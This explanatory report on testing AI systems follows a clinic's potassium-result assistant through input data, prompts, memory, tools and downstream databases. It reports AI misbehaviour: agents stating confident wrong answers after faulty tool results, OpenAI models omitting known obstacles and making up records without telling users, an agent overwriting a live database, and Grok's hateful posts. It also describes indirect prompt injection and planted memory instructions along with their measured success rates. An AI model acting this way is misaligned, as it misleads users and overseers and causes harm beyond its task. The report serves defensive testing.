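The explanation involving outdated data comes from the press, most fully from a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials, some directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. In their account, US intelligence still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence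 database. The old classification went into Maven, the military's targeting and command software, which cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site.

The public accounts are not fully consistent. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Images of that age would date from about 2019, after the commercial image with the play markings. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found the US relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior commander was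 at the site and failed to verify it adequately. An unverified claim about who was there would be a different fault from an old label on a building, and both could have contributed.

Palantir, which makes Maven, denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said there was no evidence that it was, and that the company was "not responsible for the underlying data". According to one unnamed person, Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target. This suggests such a check was feasible, but not that its absence caused the strike.

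The Pentagon has published no findings. Lawmakers demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and O'Connor found them still unreleased on 26 November. Without them, outsiders cannot establish what Maven showed its users or whether staff working without Maven would have caught the old classification. If the press account is right, staff relied on the software to check the age of the data, while the software's maker thought the government was responsible for doing so.

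### Checks on incoming data and what they miss

The clinic can run several checks before a result reaches the model.

An age limit rejects any value older than a set time. The limit should depend on how fast the quantity changes, since potassium can change within hours and a blood group hardly ever does. The system should measure age from when the nurse takes the sample, because a result that arrives today may come from blood drawn last week. An age limit cannot catch an old value with a new date, such as last month's result entered under today's date or an old entry that someone saved again without rechecking it.

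A completeness count compares the number of records sent with the number received to find missing records. If the laboratory sent 1,000 results and the patient record gained 997, three are missing. But if the feed loses one result and duplicates another, the totals still match. Comparing lists of sample numbers reveals that error, but not a tube that disappeared on the way to the laboratory. To find a missing tube, the clinic has to start from the list of tests its doctors ordered.

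Range and unit checks would stop a potassium of 63 or 24.6, and any result stated in an unusual unit. They let through any error that gives a plausible value, such as 4.4 in place of 6.3. If the range is too narrow, they can also cause harm by rejecting a true result. A true potassium of 7.5 is an emergency, so the software should pass rejected results to a nurse instead of deleting them.

To avoid attaching records to the wrong person, the clinic can require both the patient number and the date of birth to match. This catches a mistyped number, but it doesn't help when a nurse swaps the labels on two patients' blood tubes, because each label is still valid. Comparing a result with the patient's earlier values sometimes reveals the swap, but potassium varies too much for this to be reliable.

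Checking data against a second source can expose errors that look plausible. For example, staff might compare a random 50 of the day's 1,000 results with the laboratory's own log. If 20 of the 1,000 are outdated, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 65%. If only one is outdated each day, the chance is 5% a day, and staff would need 59 days to have a 95% chance of finding one. Software that compares all 1,000 would find it on the first day. Neither method can find a mistake that appears in both sources, such as a misreading by the measuring instrument. The two sources also have to be connected. In the press account of Minab, the analyst's note was a second source, but it never reached the database that informed targeting.

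Provenance is a record of where each value came from, when, and which programs changed it. It catches few errors on its own. It is mainly useful for checking whether two sources are independent and, after staff find an error, for finding other records that came by the same route. It cannot reveal a bad measurement at the start of the chain, and if a feed attaches false dates, the recorded history will also be false.

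All of these checks can pass when the population changes, because each record is still correct. To detect the change, the clinic has to watch daily totals, such as the number of results at 6.0 or above. A jump from 5 to 40 is easy to spot, but a slow rise over two years is harder to notice, and so is a change in something the clinic does not count, such as its patients' ages.

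## Prompts, untrusted text and memory

After a result passes the clinic's checks, software adds it to the model's input alongside text from several other sources. The model cannot reliably distinguish text it should follow as instructions from text it should use only as information.

### How the software assembles the input

For the clinic's potassium result of 6.3, the model's input includes the system prompt, any notes from memory and the retrieved text. The second run adds the free times and the model's own earlier request, and would also include any reply from the patient.

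The software joins these pieces end to end. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in assistants, writes the simplest version as

*p* = [*M* ∥ *q*],

where *p* is the finished input, *M* is the set of saved memories, *q* is the user's new query, and ∥ means placing one text after the other. Many products include every saved memory, relevant or not.

The model reads its prompt as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Markers in the sequence label each piece as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give some labels more authority than others. But the markers are also tokens, and the model processes them through the same computation as the rest of the text. Ordinary database software can keep commands separate from data, so it can store the surname "Delete" without treating it as a command. A language model has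 no such barrier and relies on a learned tendency to follow instructions in the right pieces, which can fail.

The software around a model decides where each piece of text goes in the model's input, and that position affects how much authority the text has. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), the test software appended lessons that a model had drawn from earlier tasks to the system prompt, with a header describing them as guidance to adapt. Even with that header, a mistaken lesson in the system prompt can look much like an order from the developer.

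### A change of prompt is a change of system

Editing the system prompt changes the system but not the model core. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that such an edit can alter an AI's behaviour quickly, without a full update. He was talking about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which soon became the best-known example.

Grok's account on the social network X answers users who mention it. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI apologised a few days later. In a statement quoted in NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*, it blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which it called "independent of the underlying language model". "Upstream" here means earlier in the flow of data.

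At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update caused the software to add a set of old instructions to the bot's input. xAI disabled the bot 16 hours later, at about 3:13 p.m. the next day. Staff then ran experiments to see which instructions mattered and identified three. One told the bot not to fear offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led the bot to go along with hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused. A personal website, *groks instructies*, has a copy of xAI's full statement.

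xAI deleted the instructions and simulated the posts and threads that had set off the replies, to confirm that the problem was gone. It also added monitoring and new steps before release. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it rewrote the surrounding code and began publishing the new system prompt.

xAI reported that no other service using its Grok models was affected, which supports its explanation, but outsiders cannot check the experiments. Engadget noted that some replies contained Nazi references without any prompting from users, which fits poorly with the idea that the bot was echoing them. xAI had also edited the system prompt on purpose at about the same time. Fortune reported that the new version told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" views as long as they were substantiated. The apology does not discuss that edit.

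"Independent of the language model" is also an overstatement. None of the appended instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, and a different model might have followed all of them without praising Hitler or anyone like him. The harm came from the combination of these instructions, this model and the posts it was reading.

In the statement, xAI says it usually tests the model alone and then the whole bot with its system prompt and tools. This is sound practice, but xAI did not say whether it tested the 7 July update this way. Two months earlier, the company had blamed another incident on an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt (404 Media, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, 2025).

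### Testing a prompt before and after an edit

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. To test a change to a prompt, testers run the same cases with the old and new versions and keep everything else the same. Singapore AISI recommends keeping such test sets after release and comparing a system with its earlier versions.

Suppose the clinic adds a line to the prompt asking the assistant not to alarm patients. Its testers have 200 stored results, each with a known right action. They run every case several times because the model's output varies. If a case goes wrong 10% of the time, testers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

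Say each case is run ten times, and wrong actions rise from 12 in 2,000 runs (0.6%) with the old prompt to 40 (2%) with the new one. Runs of the same case tend to give the same result, so the 2,000 runs aren't independent, and counting cases is safer. Suppose failures became more common in 14 cases and less common in two, with no change in 184. If the edit had no effect, increases and decreases would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

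The testers should then read the 14 cases. If they include patients above 6.0 whom the assistant now invites for next week, the clinic should reject the edit for adding dangerous failures, even if it also fixed a hundred clumsy text messages and lowered the overall failure rate.

In the Grok incident, code appended the instructions, so a tester who copied the official system prompt into the model would have missed them. Testers have to use the input that the real software assembles, and they have to rerun the test whenever anyone changes that software, even if the prompt file stays the same. A simple first step is to save the complete input for a few cases before and after each release and compare the two texts line by line, which would have revealed the unexpected instructions immediately. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a public guide, also advises testers to use the same model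 version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as the live product, and to report rates instead of a single pass or fail.

Outsiders can also test the effects of prompt edits. The New York Times put the same questions to Grok after successive edits. According to The Decoder, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July 2025, but answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left. An edit can therefore affect some subjects more than others, which is a reason to include test cases on subjects it doesn't mention.

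### Outside text that the model treats as an instruction

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions in text that is not authorized to give them. In the direct form, the user supplies the text. In the indirect form, the text is in something the system reads while doing its job, so an attacker needs no access to the conversation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents, database records and replies from other software as possible sources of such text. At the clinic, it could be in a scanned letter. An injected instruction can change the task itself, unlike a false potassium value, which misleads the model about the patient.

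Testing an agent only through its chat window would understate the risk. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a 2025 competition in which indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. One attack made an agent disclose another patient's record.

A test should vary where untrusted text enters the system, because results differ greatly between entry points. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran 169 cases against the agent OpenClaw with each of five models, using real but test-controlled email, chat and file accounts. Overall attack success rates ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks through email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model, while attacks through group chats succeeded every time with all five. The likely reason, which Zhao and colleagues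 found by reading OpenClaw's code, is that it labelled messages from anyone in the group as text from the user, but labelled other outside content as tool results.

The overall score therefore depends on the mix of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 18 of the 169 cases, and 15 of those failures were in group chats. Without the group-chat cases, its failure rate falls from 10.7% to 3 in 154, or about 2%. The lower rate is more relevant to a clinic whose assistant reads letters but joins no group chats, while the higher rate is a concern for a clinic that plans to add a chat group for nurses.

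The risk also depends on what the model is able to do. In Anthropic's tests of the same model, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. The clinic should test each set of tools it plans to allow, because an assistant that can cancel appointments can do damage that one limited to reading records cannot.

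Testers must also define harm before they start. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) named a specific harmful action for nearly all of its 41 scenarios, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. A tester who read only the replies would have missed these successes, so the check has to cover tool calls. The choice of judge also affects the measured rate of compromise. In *INFUSE* (2026), a language model acting as judge counted 19.6% of runs as compromised on average, while an automatic rule counted 15.4%.

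In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike many real attackers, the participants could see the conversation and knew the target action. But their skill limited what the test could find, so a low success rate is evidence of resistance to the attackers who took part. OpenAI's automated tester succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a replica of the competition, while human testers had succeeded in only a small share (Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026)).

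The newest comparison is a public tracker that the security firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time (iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). They compromised Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time (Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*). These figures are not comparable with the competition's, which count single attempts. An independent 0.5% chance of success on each attempt would give about a 7% chance of at least one success in 15.

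### Errors that return from memory

A mistake saved in memory can outlast the conversation that produced it. *MemGuard* (2026) sorts the possible faults by stage. A system can fail to save a fact, fail to update it, invent a fact, or fail to retrieve one it saved correctly.

*MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in the memory of a system built on one open model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, across 20 test scenes, and followed each error to the final answer. Distorting a saved fact raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points compared with a control edit. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distortions were still in memory. The wrong answers cited the altered record 97% of the time, so a check that only tests whether a saved record supports the answer would probably approve most of them. When the model had to diagnose the fault without feedback, it found nothing wrong in two-thirds of these cases.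 Results from one small model can't give a rate for current products, but the difficulty is general because a false note in the right format doesn't trigger an error.

Some systems rewrite their memory as a running summary, and *KEEPER* (2026) illustrates how a wrong claim can pass from one version to the next. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that errors can persist over several turns and remain in the system after they disappear from the visible replies. Repairing the memory worked better than repairing only the later questions the error had influenced, and repairing both removed almost all of the effect. A system may therefore apologize and correct its answer in the chat but keep the error in memory.

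An outdated preference is different because the note was correct when the system saved it. *STALE* (2026) tested models with 1,200 questions across 400 scenarios in which later information invalidated an earlier memory without directly contradicting it. Models that recognised a memory as outdated did not always act on the new information, and they were easily misled by questions that assumed the old information was still true. Asking the clinic's assistant whether a patient's preference has changed is therefore a weak test, so testers should ask it to book something.

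Information can also reach the wrong person. Suppose a mother and her adult daughter share a mobile phone, and the clinic's software files memories under the phone number. The mother's notes on her medicines then enter the input for her daughter's result. Both women's records are correct, and nothing in the model's input shows that the notes belong to someone else.

Finally, someone can plant content in the assistant's memory. If a letter contains an injected instruction and the assistant saves a note based on it, the instruction can return in every later session, labelled as the clinic's own memory, even after the letter is deleted.

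A model's earlier output can return to it through web search, even without a memory feature. After Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, the posts spread online. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, xAI later explained that when users asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the meme. The company changed the prompt again.

### Why the clinic has to test more than one session

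On Tuesday the clinic's patient wrote, "I can't come before noon today", and the assistant left out "today" when it saved the note. Suppose a new potassium result of 6.1 arrives at 9:00 on Friday, when the only free appointments are at 10:20 and 11:00.

| Test | Memory at the start | What the assistant does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday alone | Empty | Keeps the 15:40 appointment and saves the note | Pass |
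| Friday alone | Empty | Books 10:20 | Pass |
| Tuesday, then Friday | Empty on Tuesday, the note on Friday | Rejects both times and books Monday | Fail |

The two single-session tests pass every time, because the fault appears only when one session writes the note and another reads it. Inspecting the memory store after Tuesday's test might expose the missing word, but it would not catch a correctly saved preference that had gone out of date by Friday.

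Testers can move the test system's clock forward instead of waiting three days. They must let the assistant write the note, because typing it into memory by hand skips the step that lost the word "today". They also need to keep memory between the sessions of one test but clear it before repeating the test, or memory from the first run will affect the second. Regression tests of a prompt usually start each run with the same memory, so they can miss these faults.

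To look for leaks between patients, testers can give one invented patient an unusual fact, such as an allergy to a made-up drug, and then open a session for a second patient. They should search for the drug's name in everything the model receives in that session, as well as in its reply. OWASP AI Exchange likewise treats retrieval as having failed if it returns records the user isn't allowed to see, even if the model doesn't use them.

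## Tools that fail or return wrong results

An agent that doubts a value can call a tool to look it up elsewhere, but the tool's result can be as wrong as a record or a saved memory. In two experiments from late 2026, researchers deliberately broke the tools that agents were using. The agents usually recognised error messages but often accepted wrong results that looked plausible.

### The five steps of a tool call

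On Tuesday, after processing the potassium value of 6.3, the clinic's model core calls the booking tool to find which appointments are free that day. The call goes through five steps, and each can go wrong.

1. Choice: the model core picks a tool from the descriptions in its input. It may pick the wrong one, such as a tool that lists only routine appointments, or call none and make up a time.
2. Arguments: the model core writes the details of the request, such as the date and the kind of appointment. It may write the wrong date in the right format. It may also use an argument name that the tool's maker has since changed, so the tool rejects the call.
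3. Execution: ordinary software runs the request against the appointments database. The connection may time out, the login may have expired, or the search may stop halfway. Trying again is harmless here because the tool only reads, but repeating a call that writes could create a second booking.
4. Result: the tool turns what it found into text, and the surrounding software adds that text to the model's input. The software may cut off a long list, or supply a copy that it saved this morning.
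5. Interpretation: the model core reads the result and decides what to do next. It may misread a time, or wrongly take an empty list to mean a full day.

One step may report an error that the next step hides. If a search stops halfway, the database reports an error, but a badly written tool may discard it and return an empty list.

Mistakes in choosing a tool, writing its arguments or interpreting its result come from the model core, while faults in the execution and the result itself come from the software around it. A trace helps a tester tell them apart if it records the exact request and response. A request for the wrong date suggests a mistake in the arguments. If the request was right but the list of free appointments came back empty, the tester has to check the appointments database, because the trace can't show whether the day was really full.

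### What four agents did with nine faults

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a test environment with real files, real databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. They wrote 30 tasks, each needing a minimum of two to seven tool calls. Every task had a known right answer and a second route to it in case one tool failed. Software between the agent and its tools caused a chosen fault at a chosen call. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared up half the time when the agent tried again. The other six kinds of fault never cleared up, so the agent had to find another route or report that the data was unavailable.

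Four agents completed 2,100 runs with a fault. A separate language model compared each final answer with the right one and sorted the runs into correct answers, confident wrong answers (which Kaynar and colleagues call fabrications) and honest failures. The honest failures include runs in which the agent reported the data as unavailable, but also runs in which it stated no result or never answered. At the clinic, an assistant that never answers leaves the patient without an appointment.

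Correct recovery ranged from 18.9% of runs for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4. Confident wrong answers occurred in 5.5% of runs for DeepSeek-V4 and up to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, in 62.9% of runs, but gave a confident wrong answer in 19.0%, more than three times DeepSeek-V4's rate.

The results also differed by fault:

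| Fault | Confident wrong answer | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Script ended with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
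| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

"Partial data" means the tool returned a shortened or altered result with no error. In 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, it left the result unchanged, for example because the result had only one row. The rate of wrong answers on data that was actually incomplete is therefore probably higher than 38.3%.

The 78.1% for denied permission is partly due to the test's rules, which barred agents from changing a file's permissions. Hardly any agents found another way to the answer. When the researchers lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's reached only 4.2%.

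Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the kind of fault than on the model, but this result comes mostly from one fault, partial data. Across the other eight faults, the rate of confident wrong answers ranged from 6.1% to 16.4%, a narrower range than the one between models. They calculate that the kind of fault explains 6.1% of the variance in these answers and the model 3.8%, so most of the variance comes from other things, such as the task and chance.

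A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the content of a result matters. On 27 tasks, the researchers broke the same call each time but varied what the agent received. After misleading partial data, agents gave a confident wrong answer in 35.2% of runs and a correct one in 42.0%. After a plain statement that the data was unavailable, they gave a confident wrong answer in 16.0% and a correct one in 60.5%. The rate of honest failures hardly differed (22.8% and 23.5%), so the plain statement presumably led more agents to try the second route, where they found the right answer.

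When a fault never cleared, agents gave confident wrong answers most often (20.7%) if they had retried a visibly failing call at most once, and least often (7.0%) after three or more retries. Part of this difference comes from how the runs were grouped, because a shortened result never fails visibly and so always falls in the low-retry group. For denied permission and missing logins alone, the rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried, so persistence itself seems to make little difference. With partial or malformed data, agents rarely had a reason to try again, and in 91% of the runs they repeated the faulty call at most once, which Kaynar and colleagues call "silent ingestion".

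### Half of the revenue

In the researchers' example, an agent had to report a company's revenue. The tool returned only half of the rows, without an error, and the agent answered "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was 48,750, so the answer was about a third too low. The agent added up the rows it received correctly, but wrongly claimed to have covered all of them. "Fabrication" is an odd name for this mistake, because the agent made up no numbers.

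Kaynar and colleagues also tested a remedy called the Monitor. A second, stronger model watches the run and can advise the agent once an error appears. When the agent submits its final answer, code checks whether the answer's main values appear in any tool output, and recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved. A language model then checks only whether the agent has drifted from the original question. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise its answer.

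Across all faults, the Monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut confident wrong ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. Much of the benefit depends on checking numbers with code. An early version used a language model to judge whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones. With the final version, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 6.9 percentage points fewer confident wrong answers but also 5.7 points fewer correct ones.

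The Monitor helped much less with partial data, where confident wrong answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, because there was no error to trigger it. The final check also misses the fault, since code that recalculates the revenue from the agent's rows gets the same 32,000 and the answer passes. Comparing an answer with the tool outputs can show whether the answer follows from them, but not whether they are complete. To test completeness, the checker needs a count of what should be there, such as the number of rows in the database.

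### How often agents object to a result

A wrong answer does not show whether the agent missed a tool's fault or noticed it but could not work around it. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured noticing and recovery separately. In 1,920 trials, six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated services such as travel booking, share trading and messaging. In most trials, one tool either timed out, disappeared, rejected an argument as if its name had changed, or returned a plausible wrong value. To make a wrong value, the test software changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. The other trials had no fault.

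A language model then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was not told which trials contained a fault. On a sample of 92 trials, its judgements matched a person's 85.9% of the time.

| What the tool did | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| Worked normally | 26.8% | 63.3% |
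| Timed out | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Disappeared | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Rejected a renamed argument | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Returned a plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Overall, agents objected to 91.3% of explicit errors and 58.8% of plausible wrong values. The second figure is uncertain because there were only 24 tasks; its 95% confidence interval is 45.7% to 71.2%.

On its own, 58.8% might suggest that agents catch most wrong values. But they also objected to 26.8% of results when the call had succeeded, so some of their objections to wrong values were probably not responses to the fault. Suppose agents object to 26.8% of results whatever the tool does, and notice a share *d* of the faults in the rest. Then

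0.268 + 0.732 × *d* = 0.588,

which gives *d* ≈ 0.44. The same calculation for explicit errors gives about 0.88, so on this estimate agents notice explicit errors twice as often as wrong values.

False alarms also waste staff time. If 20 of the clinic's 1,000 daily results were outdated and the assistant flagged results at these rates, it would flag about 12 of the 20 outdated results and about 263 of the 980 correct ones. A nurse who checked every flagged result would find an outdated one about once in 23 checks.

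Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the simulated service in exactly the same state as the same model's own fault-free run. This way, tasks that the model cannot do anyway are not counted against the fault. But the models' choices vary by chance, so even two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. That is the baseline for recovery. After a wrong value, 60.4% of runs matched, which is close to the baseline. Without it, a tester would attribute the mismatch in almost 40% of runs to the fault. Only the missing tool clearly changed the final state.

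Wrong values can still do harm. The fault changed what the agent read but left the service's own data correct, so in many tasks the main damage would be a false statement to the user, which the end state does not record. In the clinic, though, the value determines whether the assistant books an appointment, so a false 4.4 would leave the appointments database missing a row.

Noticing a fault may not be enough to recover from it. Across all kinds of fault combined, agents that objected recovered 55.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those that did not. Within each kind of fault, agents that noticed did recover more often, but this link weakened once Kraishan also controlled for the model.

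### Why silent faults get through

The rates in the two studies are not directly comparable. Kaynar and colleagues counted wrong final answers, and in their tests repeating a call still returned partial data. Kraishan counted objections and end states, and the wrong value appeared only once, so a second call would have returned the true one. Kraishan also reports outcomes without a fault, whereas Kaynar and colleagues give none for their 360 fault-free runs, so some of their 17.3% may be mistakes that the agents would have made anyway. Their comparison of different results from the same broken call largely avoids this problem.

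Despite these differences, both studies found that agents cope worst with faults that produce no error message. An agent can recognise an error message without knowing anything about the task, but to catch a wrong value it needs an expectation to compare the value with. Kraishan describes clues that agents could use, such as a fuel level higher than the tank can hold or a list that was longer a moment ago. Other wrong values, such as a share price that is 20% too high, may give no more of a clue than the clinic's outdated potassium records. Neither study measured how many of its silent faults a careful reader could have detected from the input, so some of the 41% of wrong values that passed without objection may have been impossible to detect.

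Telling agents to be careful did not reliably help. Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking two models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, and the rate at which they objected to silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to state a value they had not obtained from a tool. Confident wrong answers fell from 15% to 6% after denied permission, but went from 38% to 40% after partial data. The agent in the revenue example would have obeyed this instruction, since all its numbers came from a tool.

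Findings seem mixed on whether reasoning helps agents handle faulty tool results. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Kraishan found that reasoning models flagged faulty results 9.3 percentage points less often than their sibling models without extended reasoning, although they changed their next action more often. The conflict may be partly due to measurement, because Kraishan's judge relied on what the agent wrote next and would count a reasoning model as having missed a problem if it changed course without mentioning it.

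A more promising remedy is to redesign the tool so that it reports its faults. The clinic's booking tool could return a count and the time of the search along with its list of free times, and an error whenever the search does not finish. If it can retrieve only half of the list, it should return only the error. The experiment that varied the result of one broken call supports this choice, since agents gave fewer than half as many confident wrong answers after a plain denial as after partial data. However, this remedy works only for faults that the tool can detect, and a tool that reads an outdated database detects no error.

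### Stronger models and unreported obstacles

Neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, so the exact rates probably don't apply to them. DeepSeek-V4 did best of Kaynar and colleagues' four agents. After a plain denial in the experiment with varied results, it never gave a confident wrong answer, but after partial data it did so in 25% of runs. This suggests that better models may stop making mistakes with loud faults well before they stop making them with silent ones.

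OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, reports that models get better at spotting inconsistencies in tool responses as they become more capable, which also makes artificial tests easier for them to recognise. The improvement should help when a fault leaves a clue. However, the same post reports that audits of OpenAI's models still found cases in which a model made up replacement records without telling the user. It does not give a rate.

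An agent can also notice an obstacle and leave it out of its report. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test in which a task would normally need a web search but the search tool is unavailable. The test counts how often the model's final message fails to acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

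The next release was worse in this respect. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), calls these "known obstacles". This problem differs from silent ingestion because these models had met the obstacle and did not report it, while the agent in the revenue example gave no sign of knowing that half the rows were missing.

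Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This fits the results on prompts, because an instruction to report problems can work when the agent knows about the problem. But the instructions are part of Codex, not the model. OpenAI had run its deception tests on GPT-6 Astra without the standard instructions against such behaviour that its products include. A clinic that builds on the bare model would have to write and test similar instructions.

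For that test, the clinic can make the booking tool unavailable while a potassium result of 6.3 is waiting. The trace will show the failed call, and testers can check whether the assistant's message to the nurse mentions it. They should then repeat the test with a booking tool that returns only half of the free times and no error, because an assistant that reports every failed call may still wrongly tell the nurse that the afternoon is full.

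## Databases, workflows and notifications that receive the output

After the clinic's assistant requests the 15:40 appointment, ordinary software books it and sends the messages. These later stages can stop a bad decision before it hurts anyone, but they can also introduce errors when the assistant's decision was good.

### When a right output still causes harm

The model's output can be right or wrong, and later stages can limit a problem or make it worse. The table shows all four combinations for a patient whose potassium is 6.3.

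| | Later stages contain the problem | Later stages make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Right output** | The assistant books 15:40. The text fails because her number has changed, and the failed delivery puts her on the nurse's call list. | The assistant books 15:40. The text fails and the alert goes to an inbox nobody reads, so she stays at home. |
| **Wrong output** | The assistant asks for next Tuesday. The database rejects any later date for a potassium of 6.0 or more and passes the case to the nurse. | The assistant cancels her repeat test by mistake. The workflow texts her not to come and gives her place to someone else. |

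A patient who never hears about her appointment is in as much danger as one whose result the assistant misread, but a test that checks only the model's output would miss the failure to inform her.

The relative size of the two risks is easy to work out. Let *w* be the share of dangerous results that the model handles wrongly, *c* the share of those mistakes that later stages catch, and *d* the share of correct outputs that later stages lose. The share of patients who miss their repeat test is then

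*w* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*) × *d*.

Suppose the model gets 1% of results wrong, and later stages catch half of its mistakes but lose 2% of its correct outputs. In total, about 2.5% of results would fail. The clinic sees five dangerous results a day, or 1,825 a year, so about 45 patients a year would miss a test. A perfect model would reduce that number to about 37, while losing no correct outputs in the later stages would reduce it to nine.

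A check that catches wrong bookings should also keep a record of them. Otherwise the clinic sees only good results, and may remove the check because it seems to do nothing.

### Five faults in databases and workflows

An AI system can make an otherwise correct change to the wrong database or record. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, denseflux, a customer of the hosting company Railway, described asking an agent to set up a new program beside a live application. The agent created a database for the program but connected the program to the live database instead, overwriting the live data. The customer had no backup, and Railway declined to restore the data. The clinic can guard against changes to the wrong record by giving the assistant credentials that work only for the patient whose result has just arrived. Testers then submit a booking under another patient's number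 and check that the database rejects it.

Retries cause a different fault. Suppose the database saves the 15:40 booking but its reply gets lost. The assistant tries again with the next free time, and the patient now has two appointments, one of which somebody else may need. The usual safeguard is for the tool to attach an identifier to the request. If a second request arrives with the same identifier, the database returns the existing booking instead of making a new one.

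The key used to detect duplicate requests has to identify the purpose of the request, not the attempt. If the software makes a new key for every tool call, a model that calls the tool again will create a second booking. A key built from the laboratory's sample number would prevent this while still allowing a booking for next month's sample. Testers can check this by letting the database save the row, discarding its reply, waiting for the retry and counting the rows.

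A booking can also stop halfway. The database has to add a row and mark 15:40 as taken, and if the software crashes in between, the patient has an appointment at a time that still looks free. Most databases can group changes into a transaction, which saves all of them or none. Testers can stop the program after each change in turn and check that the database holds either a complete booking or none. Undoing a transaction can't unsend a text message, so the workflow should send the text only after the transaction has succeeded. Otherwise, the patient may arrive for an appointment that doesn't exist.

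Excessive permissions cause damage only when something else goes wrong. The assistant needs to read free times and add bookings, so its credentials should allow only that. Testers should use those credentials to send the forbidden commands themselves and check that the database rejects every one. Asking the assistant to delete a record is a poor test, because a refusal shows only how the model behaved on that occasion.

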